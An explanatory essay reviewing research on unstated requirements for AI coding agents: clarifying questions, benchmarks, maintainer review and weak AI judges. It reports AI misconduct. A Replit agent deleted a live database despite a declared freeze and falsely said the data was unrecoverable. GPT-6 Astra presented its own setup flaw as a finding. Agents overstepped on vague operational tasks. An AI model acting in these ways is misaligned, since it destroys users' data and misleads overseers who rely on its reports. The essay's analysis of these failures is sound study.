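An agent may leave out a great deal when it writes instructions, even with all the code available. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had agents write instruction files for five small Python libraries and then rebuild the libraries from those files alone. About 13% of GPT-5.4's rebuilds passed all the original tests, and none of the rebuilds by Gemma 4, a smaller model, did. This was an unusually hard test, because instruction files don't normally have to replace the code. But it suggests that an agent should use such a file as a guide to the code and still read the code.

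Agents also break rules they have read. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a system called ContextCov, which turns the rules in an instruction file into automatic checks. Agents followed the rules 88.3% of the time with these checks and 67.0% of the time with the instructions alone. For a rule such as "never remove a deprecated value," a check is therefore safer than a written instruction. But a team can write a check only for a rule that someone has stated precisely.

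### The cost of reasons nobody recorded

A check can protect the deprecated values without anyone knowing why they matter, but the team will need the reason when it wants to replace the old data format. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) calls a lack of recorded goals, constraints and reasons "intent debt". It describes a student team whose software project stalled in the eighth week of a course. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions. They had lost what Naur called the theory of their program, and had no written reasons to help them rebuild it.

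Osmani (2026) argues in *The Intent Debt* that coding agents make these gaps a bigger problem. New employees used to learn the reasons gradually from conversations and code reviews, so missing records caused trouble mainly when somebody joined or left. Because agents begin most sessions with no memory of the project, the same trouble now recurs in every session, for every agent the team runs.

Osmani gives the example of a 300-millisecond delay in a program. Somebody may have chosen it to make the program pleasant to use, because it did well in a performance test, or without thinking about it. Osmani expects an agent to invent a confident explanation, and considers that worse than admitting it doesn't know.

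Osmani doesn't measure these harms, and he goes too far in claiming that an agent can only fabricate the reason. The agent might find it in a note attached to an old change. The history might also show a quick reversal, like the one in the billing job's schedule, which would at least suggest that the number mattered. If nobody left such a trace, neither further reading nor practice will reveal the reason, because an agent that rewrote the function would learn only that the delay should be 300 milliseconds.

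If AGENTS.md recorded every reason, agents would have to read them all in every session. Osmani recommends recording the reasons for choices where a mistake would do serious damage, and keeping short records of decisions as people make them. When an agent opens a piece of code, a tool could show it the relevant record, as PRAXIS does with its lessons.

Storey also recommends recording reasons at the time of the decision, because they are difficult and sometimes impossible to recover later. Some practitioners disagree and think a team can reconstruct whatever it needs. PRAXIS and Meta's project give this view some support when all the team needs is a rule that its code already follows. Storey also worries that a team that leaves the documentation to AI may never develop its own understanding. Its members would then be less likely to notice when one of the agents' notes is wrong.

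## Incomplete requests: guessing the missing requirements or asking for them

Sometimes neither the code nor anyone's notes can settle what a request means. The developer who wanted the frontend updated for her new course_name field didn't say which screens should show it, so an agent could guess or ask her. If it does neither, she has to notice the omission and raise it herself.

*π-Bench* (2026) tracks these outcomes for AI assistants that work for five simulated professionals over many sessions. GPT-5.4, the best of nine models tested, handled 67% of the unstated requirements on its own initiative, either by guessing correctly or by asking the right question, and the users had to supply the rest. The score counts guesses and questions equally, but guessing and asking go wrong in different ways, and other researchers have tested them separately.

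### Guessing from the repository

In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had nobody to ask. They collected 163 real requests (113 bug fixes and 50 new features) from 31 Python and Java projects. AI agents compared each request with the change that the project's developers eventually merged and listed the requirements that the request left out, about 4.5 per task. Two of the researchers reviewed every list.

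Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode each attempted the tasks with six language models. On average they solved 31.5% of the tasks, and the best combination, OpenCode with Kimi K3, solved 49.7%.

The researchers had another language model read the record of each failed run and identify the earliest stage at which it went wrong. Missed requirements were the largest cause in most setups and accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs. Poor planning accounted for 5.5% to 17.8%, and coding errors for 7.4% to 37.4%. The model's verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 46 of 50 cases. But counting only the earliest error raises the share attributed to missed requirements, because that stage comes first. If an agent missed a requirement and also wrote faulty code, the run counted only as a missed requirement, so some of these runs would have failed even with a complete request.

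One task comes from OpenRefine, a program for cleaning data. When people imported TSV files, which separate values with tabs, the program removed the spaces around each value even if they had turned that option off. The bug report did not specify whether to change how the program imported other formats, such as CSV, which uses commas. According to the researchers' reference answer, the fix had to leave CSV imports unchanged.

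An agent could reasonably have thought that both the TSV and CSV imports needed fixing. The developers merged a change to the TSV code only, which shows that they were content to leave CSV imports as they were, but is weaker evidence that they would have rejected a broader fix. The same doubt applies to the whole benchmark, because its "requirements" come from what developers did, and some may be only one of several acceptable choices. The judging model accepted alternative plans that achieved the same result, but each requirement had a single reference answer.

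The agents were best at recovering the purpose and scope of a request, the category that includes the OpenRefine example. They more often missed how components should communicate, how the project names and organizes its code, and exactly what its data structures mean. Codex recovered about 42% of the points in each of the last two categories. Claude Code's lowest recovery rate was 54%, for naming and organization.

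One would expect a newcomer to have these weaknesses, since a team's members know such conventions from daily work. But developers are also most likely to have had several acceptable options when choosing names and organizing code. The low scores probably reflect both ignorance of conventions and arbitrary choices by the developers, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

The program around the model also affected what agents missed. With the same DeepSeek model, Codex and Claude Code solved almost equal shares of the tasks (40.5% and 39.3%). Missed requirements accounted for 26.4% of Codex's runs and 40.5% of Claude Code's, while Codex made many more coding errors.

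### Everyday requests with clues to find

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter avoid part of this problem in their household and office requests by placing clues to each unstated requirement in a simulated phone. Two experts also checked that ordinary users would share the expectation. In one scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The phone is set to stereo, with the sound shifted toward one side. Few people would think to ask for it, but the agent also has to switch to mono, center the balance, and restart the podcast, which pauses when the sound changes to mono.

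The researchers examined 156 runs in which an agent met some of the requirements but not all, although it could have found the relevant information. Often, the agent acted without first exploring its environment. In other runs, it turned on the main feature but missed a setting the feature depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary.

On a later leaderboard from Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, Claude Opus 4.6 met every requirement in 53.2% of scenarios, compared with the earlier best of 48.3%. Its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 45.9%, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 43.9%. The margins of error are nearly seven points either way, so the newer models may not have been worse, but the scores don't show steady improvement. All of these models are now several releases old.

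Even the leading models could overlook an obvious place to check. In another scenario, a user asks the agent to delete old interview recordings to free up space. Four of the six recordings are past the 90-day retention limit, but two of those four are attached to unfinished tasks in the Reminders app. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro checked only the dates and deleted all four. Gemini 3 Flash, whose overall score was only 30.2%, checked the reminders and kept the two recordings the user still needed.

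The agents in this test could not ask questions. If an agent had listed the four recordings and asked whether to delete them, the user might have remembered the unfinished tasks.

### Asking a client who knows everything

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much asking helps. Its 100 tasks are based on software jobs that each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The researchers used GPT-6 Astra to extract 512 requirements from the recorded conversations between clients and freelancers.

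An agent starts with an incomplete request and some files. It can ask any number of questions of a simulated client, a language model that has the complete requirements. A second model checks each of the client's answers before the agent sees it. When the agent chooses to stop asking, it builds the software without further help. It passes only if the software passes every test.

GPT-6 Astra passed the most tasks, at 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63%. Astra's software met 88.5% of the individual requirements, but missing even one meant failing the task.

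The researchers gave two cheaper models different amounts of information on the same 100 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each model passed.

| What the agent could learn from the client | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 5% |
| Answers to questions asked before or during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Answers to questions asked before coding only | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

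Asking before coding closed about 62% of the gap between no answers and complete requirements for Luna, and about half of it for Flash. The 6% and 5% figures understate how well the agents guessed. The tests start each program in a particular way and require particular input and output formats, which the files only partly specified. An agent that couldn't ask might have built sensible software that failed the tests because it used a different format. Without any answers, Luna still met 37.5% of the individual requirements.

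Agents also stopped asking too soon. They could ask unlimited questions, but when they decided to start building, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. Agents could work out some of the rest from the files, but Luna did much better when given the complete requirements, which shows that it had missed a good deal.

Agents did not always understand a requirement, even after a full explanation. The researchers asked a separate copy of each agent, with the same conversation history, what the client wanted. Between 2.8% and 6.4% of the answers were wrong about requirements that the client had fully explained, and another 2.4% to 14.9% were incomplete. These errors were a smaller problem than agents' failure to ask questions.

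An agent could also understand a requirement and still fail to carry it out. In one task, Luna correctly explained that a valid but empty history should give an empty result, while malformed data should produce an error. But its program converted the input into a list before checking it, so an empty record of the wrong type became a valid empty list and raised no error.

Surprisingly, agents did worse when they could keep asking during the work. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers as they revised their code. Both models answered questions about the requirements less accurately in this condition, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers compared the timing for only these two models, so stronger agents may handle late answers better.

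### Clients who don't know

Unlike real clients, the simulated client in *SWE-Clar* knows every requirement from the beginning, including the final version of any requirement that the real client changed along the way. In the original Upwork conversations, about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request came up after the first quarter of the exchange. Some clients may have known these requirements earlier without mentioning them, but others probably worked out what they wanted only when they saw the software taking shape.

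The simulated client also needed supervision to answer accurately, even though it had the complete requirements. The checking model sent back 561 of its 4,418 answers. Of those, 46% changed from wrong to right and 2.9% from right to wrong, so the check prevented a net total of about 240 wrong answers, or 5.5% of all answers. A real client has no complete list of requirements and nobody checking her replies.

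*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. These users could give wrong answers. When one agent sensibly asked four users which year a request referred to, they all answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. Agents looking up information met a requirement that the user had left out in only 10 of the 33 cases where they asked about it. Agents asked more often on harder tasks, so this low rate doesn't show that asking hurt.

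Of the 609 questions that agents asked, only 24% concerned something the user had omitted, while 53% concerned something the user had already said and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. On tasks that involved finding information, where users left out the most, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked questions in more than 5% of runs.

The earlier billing-job calculation initially assumed that the person asked would know the answer. These results suggest that an agent should check the answers it gets against whatever it can see. For example, an agent told to use 2026 could have reported that the website had figures for 2024 and asked whether those would do.

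### Noticing that something is missing

An agent can ask only about gaps it has noticed. This is Collins's mismatched salience again, and the agent in *PRAXIS* that broke two unstated agreements had the same problem.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice gaps in a request. They took 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks that leading models could usually solve, and planted three to five gaps in each. The gaps were missing facts, ambiguous instructions or contradictions. For example, one database task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick."

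The agents could ask a simulated colleague questions, but it gave the missing information only if the question was about one of the planted gaps. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question." The researchers also made sure agents could almost never succeed by guessing.

They scored the questions in two ways. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that were about a gap. They combined the two as follows:

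Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its score is 14.5%. An agent therefore can't score well by asking about everything.

The table shows how often models from early 2026 solved a task at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, had to ask |
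|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

No model asked about more than 37% of the gaps in the software tasks, while the best found 61% in the database tasks. Trinh and colleagues think this is because models' extensive knowledge of ordinary software practice can make unwritten requirements harder to notice. A model has no standard definition of a quick pit stop, so it can recognize that it needs one. But when a request doesn't say what a program should do with a value it can't read, the model picks one of several common solutions without recognizing that it has made a choice.

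Agents noticed more gaps once they began exploring the task's materials. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the description of a database task, it asked about 11% of the gaps. When it could also explore the database and its documentation, it asked about 61%. This helps explain how an agent can overcome mismatched salience without an expert's help, since it may find while working that a term has no definition or that either of two columns could be the right one.

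The GPT models rarely detected gaps and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized that it was stuck but submitted its work without asking a question. It did this in 45% of the failures that the researchers classified as alignment problems.

These scores are already out of date. By December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7% across both kinds of task, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%. The best combined score in the April paper was about 24%, from Claude Opus 4.6. That model now scores 38.3% on the leaderboard, so changes in how Scale runs the test probably explain part of the rise, but the rise is too large for them to explain most of it.

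Training is one likely reason for the improvement. Trinh and colleagues trained a small model with a reward for each question about information that was actually missing and a penalty for each irrelevant or repeated question. The model became better at asking and solved more tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved performance on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the training taught something general about recognizing missing information.

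A high score still doesn't show that an agent would ask at the right times in an ordinary job. Every task in this test has several gaps that the agent can't fill by reading, so an agent that can't find something is right to ask. Ordinary requests also contain many gaps that an agent should fill without asking.

### Asking too often

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents ask unnecessary questions as well as whether they fail to ask necessary ones. The team had GPT-4o rewrite each of 500 well-described software issues as a vague summary. A simulated user had the original description and could answer questions from it.

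Agents solved up to 74% more of the vague issues when their instructions required them to ask questions than they did without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full issue descriptions.

The researchers then gave agents either the full description or the summary and let them decide whether to ask questions. When the instructions merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask any for 44% of the summaries. When the instructions strongly encouraged questions, that fell to 18%, and it asked unnecessary questions for only 3% of the full descriptions. With moderate encouragement, Claude Sonnet 3.5 correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time, but the other models did much worse. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instructions, while Llama 3.1 70B, when encouraged, asked questions in nearly every case, including for 93% of the full descriptions.

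These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The summaries were also unusually easy to recognize as incomplete, because they left out the code and error messages that real users often include even in vague reports.

Claude Sonnet 4 got about as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder got from six, because it read the code first and asked only about what it could not find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that a user probably wouldn't know.

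An agent can inspect the files, ask about the gaps it finds, and only then start changing code. In *HiL-Bench*, agents needed to explore before they could see most of the gaps. Agents in *SWE-Clar* did better if they finished asking before they wrote any code. These results are compatible because the *SWE-Clar* agents could inspect the files while they were still asking. This approach won't uncover gaps that appear only when the new code runs.

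Commercial coding agents already had their own tools for asking questions, but *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found that the agents rarely used them. With stronger instructions and an additional tool for asking, Codex's success rate on the *HiL-Bench* tasks rose from 7% to 53%, but Claude Code's rose only from 3% to 15%. The paper concludes that the problem is knowing when to ask, rather than asking well.

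The instructions that worked so well for Codex required it to ask even when the code implied an answer. This suits a test in which the code never contains the answer. On an ordinary project, the same instructions might make an agent ask which date format the team uses when every file shows it. The developer would soon stop reading its questions carefully.

### Gaps that don't get in the way

An agent can usually finish a task when a prohibition is missing, but a missing definition can stop it. *AM-Bench* provides the clearest evidence of this difference. It took 48 tasks and made the goal, context or constraints of each one ambiguous or left them out. It then tested five models in four agent programs, for a total of 20,160 runs.

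The task completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points when the goal was unclear, partly because some agents stopped to ask. It fell by only 2.1 points when the constraints were unclear, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points. In one scheduling task, for example, the full request told the agent to stay out of protected material, and one of the incomplete versions left out that prohibition. Agents could finish such tasks without running into a problem that would have prompted a question.

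The researchers also estimated how the results would have changed if someone had answered the agents' questions. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they substituted that agent's average result on the complete request. With answers, the agents would have completed much of the unfinished work, but most of the broken constraints would have remained. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the answer to any question, however narrow, would have supplied all the missing information.

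It would be unfair to blame an agent for breaking a rule it had no way of knowing, especially when the researchers had deliberately supplied tools that made the rules easy to break. But the result is still worrying for organizations. A manager who forgets to mention a prohibition may get finished work and no sign that anything went wrong, whereas they would probably hear about a missing goal.

Greater possible harm could give an agent another reason to ask, as it did in the billing example. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* with 69 routine operations on running software, such as deleting old branches or silencing an alert. They varied how clearly the instruction described the action, whether it identified the right object, and whether a mistake would affect a small test area or a widely used shared system.

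When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the setup. Most of the instructions were deliberately vague, so mistakes should be less common in ordinary work. But raising the stakes barely made agents less willing to act. They also ran in a mode that didn't require approval, so nobody had a chance to stop them.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes that the agent expose hidden gaps by thinking of several plausible readings of a requirement, then constructing a case in which they would lead to different results. For the OpenRefine bug, the agent could make a small CSV file with extra spaces and show that a narrow fix and a broad fix would import it differently. The user may never have thought about the scope of the fix, but she can probably say whether that file should keep its spaces.

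The proposal also covers requests that look routine but go beyond anything the agent has handled before. An agent that has processed thousands of refunds under $100 should consult someone about its first refund over $1,000, even if no rule tells it to. This would help agents respect limits that people never stated because the situation had not come up.

Both ideas depend on the agent having some reason to suspect a difference. Automated testing tools can generate many unusual cases, but they work from the readings the agent gives them. If nobody has mentioned that certain files are private, every reading the agent considers may allow it to open them, and no test case will show a disagreement.

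## Judging agents' work against standards nobody wrote down

An agent that breaks an unwritten rule usually gives no sign of it, so someone else has to notice. In software, maintainers do most of this checking. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, has measured how much maintainers' decisions about merging changes differ from automatic test results.

### Changes that pass the tests

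In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's changes, including four that had passed, and found that all 15 needed more work before a maintainer could merge them. The table shows how many had each kind of fault.

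| Fault | 4 changes that passed the tests | 11 changes that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests of the agent's own | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 3 | 8 (of 9 that needed any) |
| Formatting and similar problems | 3 | 8 |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read or maintain | 2 | 7 |

One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The agent's version passed all 26 tests. But it counted characters with new code instead of the project's existing function, checked its inputs unnecessarily, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes. The four changes that passed their tests needed about 26 minutes of fixes on average, a third of the time a typical task had taken the developers from scratch.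 These repair times are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code.

Many of these standards had, in effect, been written down. METR considered both projects well documented, and their developers discuss their work in public. The agent also had instructions to run any formatting checks the project had, yet 11 of the 15 changes had formatting or similar problems. In such cases the agent probably failed to do something it could have known about.

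Another task had a real gap in its written requirements. The agent had to write a function that performs an action on every item in a list. Its version skipped empty slots and returned the list at the end, while the developers' version did neither. The request didn't mention either behavior, and the tests didn't check for them. METR's reviewer saw the differences but wasn't sure which way of handling empty slots was right.

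Maintainers should be better placed to judge. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 changes by agents, most of which had passed the tests. These were mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged long before. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change.

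The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have refused roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. The agents' success rate was, on average, 24 percentage points higher when measured by the tests than by the maintainers' decisions. METR also estimated how long a task could be, in human working time, before Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

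Maintainers gave one main reason for rejecting each change. Some changes did not fix the problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some were of poor quality, for example verbose or inconsistent with the project's standards. So the tests missed ordinary bugs as well as violations of convention. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many attempts went from failing the tests to passing them and failing only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality.

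Surprisingly, maintainers turned down about a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted. They rated the average human change as about 90% of the way to being ready, so most of their objections were probably small. Standards may have risen since the original merge, or the person who merged the change may have been less strict. Either way, a refusal doesn't prove that an agent broke a rule the whole project shares. METR could have learned more by having two maintainers review the same changes, but in the one project that had two, it split the changes between them.

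The agents were also at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. But METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. In an article on coding evaluations, OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to confirm one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed attempts on 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid change.

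### Work an employer would send back

Unlike software projects, most office work has no tests, and the people who assign it often judge the result by standards they have never listed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined this by giving models its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

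Epoch graded the results against a rubric of the points on which it would judge an employee's work. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the points on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is a failing grade, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. The points the models missed may also be the harder ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

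In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Epoch shouldn't need a written rule against this, since most researchers anywhere would agree that a flaw in the setup is not a finding. The mistake reflects poor general research judgment more than ignorance of how Epoch works.

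The design task came closer to testing an unwritten house standard. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and still crammed too much information into its chart. An Epoch designer who did the same task made a clean, simple one. Epoch's designers know what to leave out, which Collins would call ostensive knowledge, and the model did not pick this up from the examples.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six recent models, including the successors of both leaders. None met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

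Fable and Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the 17-point gap between their scores here suggests that benchmarks miss something that matters to at least one employer. We can't tell from the scores how much of the shortfall came from unstated expectations and how much from lack of skill. A single organization also set the standard and picked the tasks, so the scores reflect its taste.

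### A freeze that nothing enforced

An overcrowded chart wastes somebody's afternoon, but an agent with access to a live system can do damage before anyone reviews its work. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit and posting publicly about his progress. According to his posts, he found on the ninth day that the agent had deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

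The agent violated an explicit constraint. Lemkin had declared a freeze, which meant that the agent was not to change anything without his permission. He posted screenshots in which the agent acknowledged the freeze and said it had run the command because it panicked. That explanation is poor evidence of what went wrong, since a language model can produce a plausible motive after the fact. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute Lemkin's account, and replied that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible."

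Nothing enforced the freeze either. It was only a message in the agent's instructions, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete live data. Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to impose a freeze, and reported that the agent broke it again soon afterwards. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one, and promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code.

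Lemkin had told the agent about the freeze, so it did not need to infer the rule, and writing the rule down again would probably have achieved little. If he had forgotten to mention it, a better guess or a well-timed question from the agent might have saved the database. Separate development and production databases would have protected the data in both cases. Many professional teams already follow this convention, but a customer new to programming may not know about it.

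The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway, and the restoration worked. An overseer who relies on the agent to explain what has happened may therefore give up on a remedy that is still available.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Human reviewers are slow, so one option is to have a second agent check the first. This works well when the second agent knows something the first did not or looks more carefully, but badly when both are missing the same information.

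Suppose agents break a team rule in 20 of every 100 changes (the numbers are invented). If a reviewing agent knew all the rules and caught 80% of the violations, four would get through. But suppose 15 of the 20 happened because nothing in the repository mentions the rule. A reviewing agent that reads the same repository would miss all 15, along with one of the other five, so 16 would get through. The team might never find out, because the reviewing agent would still catch 80% of violations if the team tested it only on written rules.

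Reviewing agents may also share the first agent's taste. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes a Meta experiment in which researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from a published computer science paper and had a model write a replacement. AI judges preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. A judge given a standard grading rubric scored the model's version higher every time. So a rubric does not necessarily correct a judge's taste, and a model that learned from such a judge might drift further from what experts write.

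The result shows that AI judges and expert authors disagree, but the standard was the published sections, and some of the replacements may have been better. Similarly, Hong found that models at Epoch preferred their own output to human work that Epoch considered superior. Another example is the reviewing agent in Heumann's game project, which believed the other agents' comments.

Meta's researchers found a way to make AI judges favor expert writing, and a model trained against those judges improved substantially. Novaknown points out that one researcher's claim to have solved the problem rests on 38 human judgments, 18 of them from authors rating sections of their own papers. The approach is still promising because the judges learn from examples of expert work, so nobody has to put the whole standard into words. A software team could try it with changes that its maintainers have accepted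 and refused.

### When the people who know the standard stop doing the work

All of these checks depend on people who can recognize good work, a skill they learned mostly by doing such work themselves. Storey uses the term cognitive debt for the growing gap between a system's structure and its team's shared understanding of how and why it works. Unlike messy code, cognitive debt is a problem in the people rather than the software. Teams that have it become less confident about changing the system, spend longer on reviews and on finding bugs, and take longer to train new colleagues.

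Developers have told Storey and others that after using AI heavily, they get lost in their own projects and find it harder to add features. Some practitioners reply that this is just poor engineering, and that clear specifications, careful reviews and good documentation would prevent it. Storey agrees in principle but thinks the incentives have changed. When AI makes it easy to produce code, a system can grow faster than even a disciplined team can understand it.

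These are reports from practitioners, and Storey gives no measurements, but part of the argument has some experimental support. Early in 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a randomized experiment in which 52 developers used a programming library they didn't know, some of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the others. They had finished slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. A single session with a new library is weak evidence of what happens to a veteran's judgment over several years, but the experiment does show that people can produce working code with AI and understand less of it.

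Reviewers may forget unwritten rules without anyone noticing, which is a worry for an overseer. A maintainer who has forgotten why the billing job runs at 03:00 won't object when an agent moves it. Reviewers will then refuse fewer changes, just as they would if the agents were getting better. An overseer could tell the difference by slipping in a few changes that break known unwritten rules and seeing whether reviewers still catch them, much as some organizations test their employees with fake scam emails.

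### What overseers can do

Of the common remedies, only review by a veteran can catch a breach of a rule nobody has stated. Naur's group A caught group B's mistakes this way. But veterans are scarce, and agents can produce changes much faster than anyone can read them. Hong and colleagues note that even when an output is mostly good, a person still has to find and fix each mistake. METR reported in 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, and it says the gap between tests and maintainers' decisions may partly explain this.

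Teams can save veterans' time by sending them only the changes where unwritten rules are likely to matter. But someone has to identify those changes, and teams rely partly on the veterans to do that. An easier precaution is to have veterans keep doing some of the work themselves, so that they keep noticing things.

Small, reversible steps limit the damage from a breach, though they don't prevent one. Lemkin got his data back because Replit kept a way to restore it. Small steps also give people an earlier chance to see something they dislike, which would suit clients like some of those in *SWE-Clar*, who may not have known what they wanted until they saw part of it.

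Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an e-mail to every customer or publishing private records. Small steps can also add up to a large mistake, as the additions to group B's compiler did. A maintainer who approves changes one at a time may need to occasionally review the whole program.

Permissions are the most dependable safeguard against serious harm because they work regardless of what the agent infers. An agent without credentials for the live database can't delete it, even if it has misunderstood the request or lost track of a freeze. One broad limit can also cover many rules that nobody thought to state. This matters because *AM-Bench* found that agents often break unwritten prohibitions without any sign of trouble.

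But permissions can't prevent most of what the maintainers in METR's study objected to. No access setting will stop an agent from writing a second version of a function that already exists, or from crowding a chart. Tight permissions also make agents less useful, and people may respond by granting more access than they should or approving requests without reading them. Strict limits make sense for actions that would be damaging and hard to reverse.

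Finally, a team can turn each refusal into a written rule. People often discover what they expect only when they see it violated, so this can capture rules that experts wouldn't think to list in advance. A maintainer who would never have thought to write "use the existing function for counting characters" can write it in a few seconds after seeing an agent do otherwise. Storey's readers recommend a similar practice, writing tests that record what the code is for.

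Maintainers refused about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, so some refusals must reflect one person's preference or a passing mood. If a team turns every refusal into a rule, agents will have to follow a growing list of contradictory demands. A team could reasonably require a second maintainer to agree before adding a rule, and it should record the reason with the rule.

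It is also hard to write the right rule. Someone who rejects a crowded chart might write that charts should have no more than six labels, and the next agent could produce a bad chart with five. It may be better to save the rejected chart beside the designer's version, with a note on what was wrong. Where a rule is precise, the team can enforce it with an automatic check.

### Will better models make this unnecessary?

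A better model could avoid many of the faults found in these studies without any new information. METR thinks better prompting could fix much of what its maintainers objected to, and does not claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the standard. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes the model as markedly better than earlier ones at understanding what users intend and restraining its own behavior. OpenAI is describing its own product, but in *SWE-Clar* Astra also did best at finding out what clients wanted and building it.

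The Remote Labor Index provides independent evidence of rapid progress. It gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent at the index's release did at least as well as the human professional on 2.5% of projects, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Clients expect a great deal that no brief mentions, so agents must be getting better at meeting unstated standards, though the index doesn't separate this from improvement in skill.

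Progress may still be slower on unstated standards than on what tests can measure. In METR's study, the success rate according to maintainers rose more slowly than the rate according to tests, by 9.6 percentage points a year. This evidence is weak, because when METR included only the models that were the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points and was not statistically significant. A lag is plausible, though, because developers train models partly with rewards that a program can calculate, and it is easier to calculate whether code passes a test than whether a maintainer would like it. METR suggests that AI judges could supply the missing rewards, but Meta's experiment indicates that developers would first have to check whether those judges share the experts' taste.

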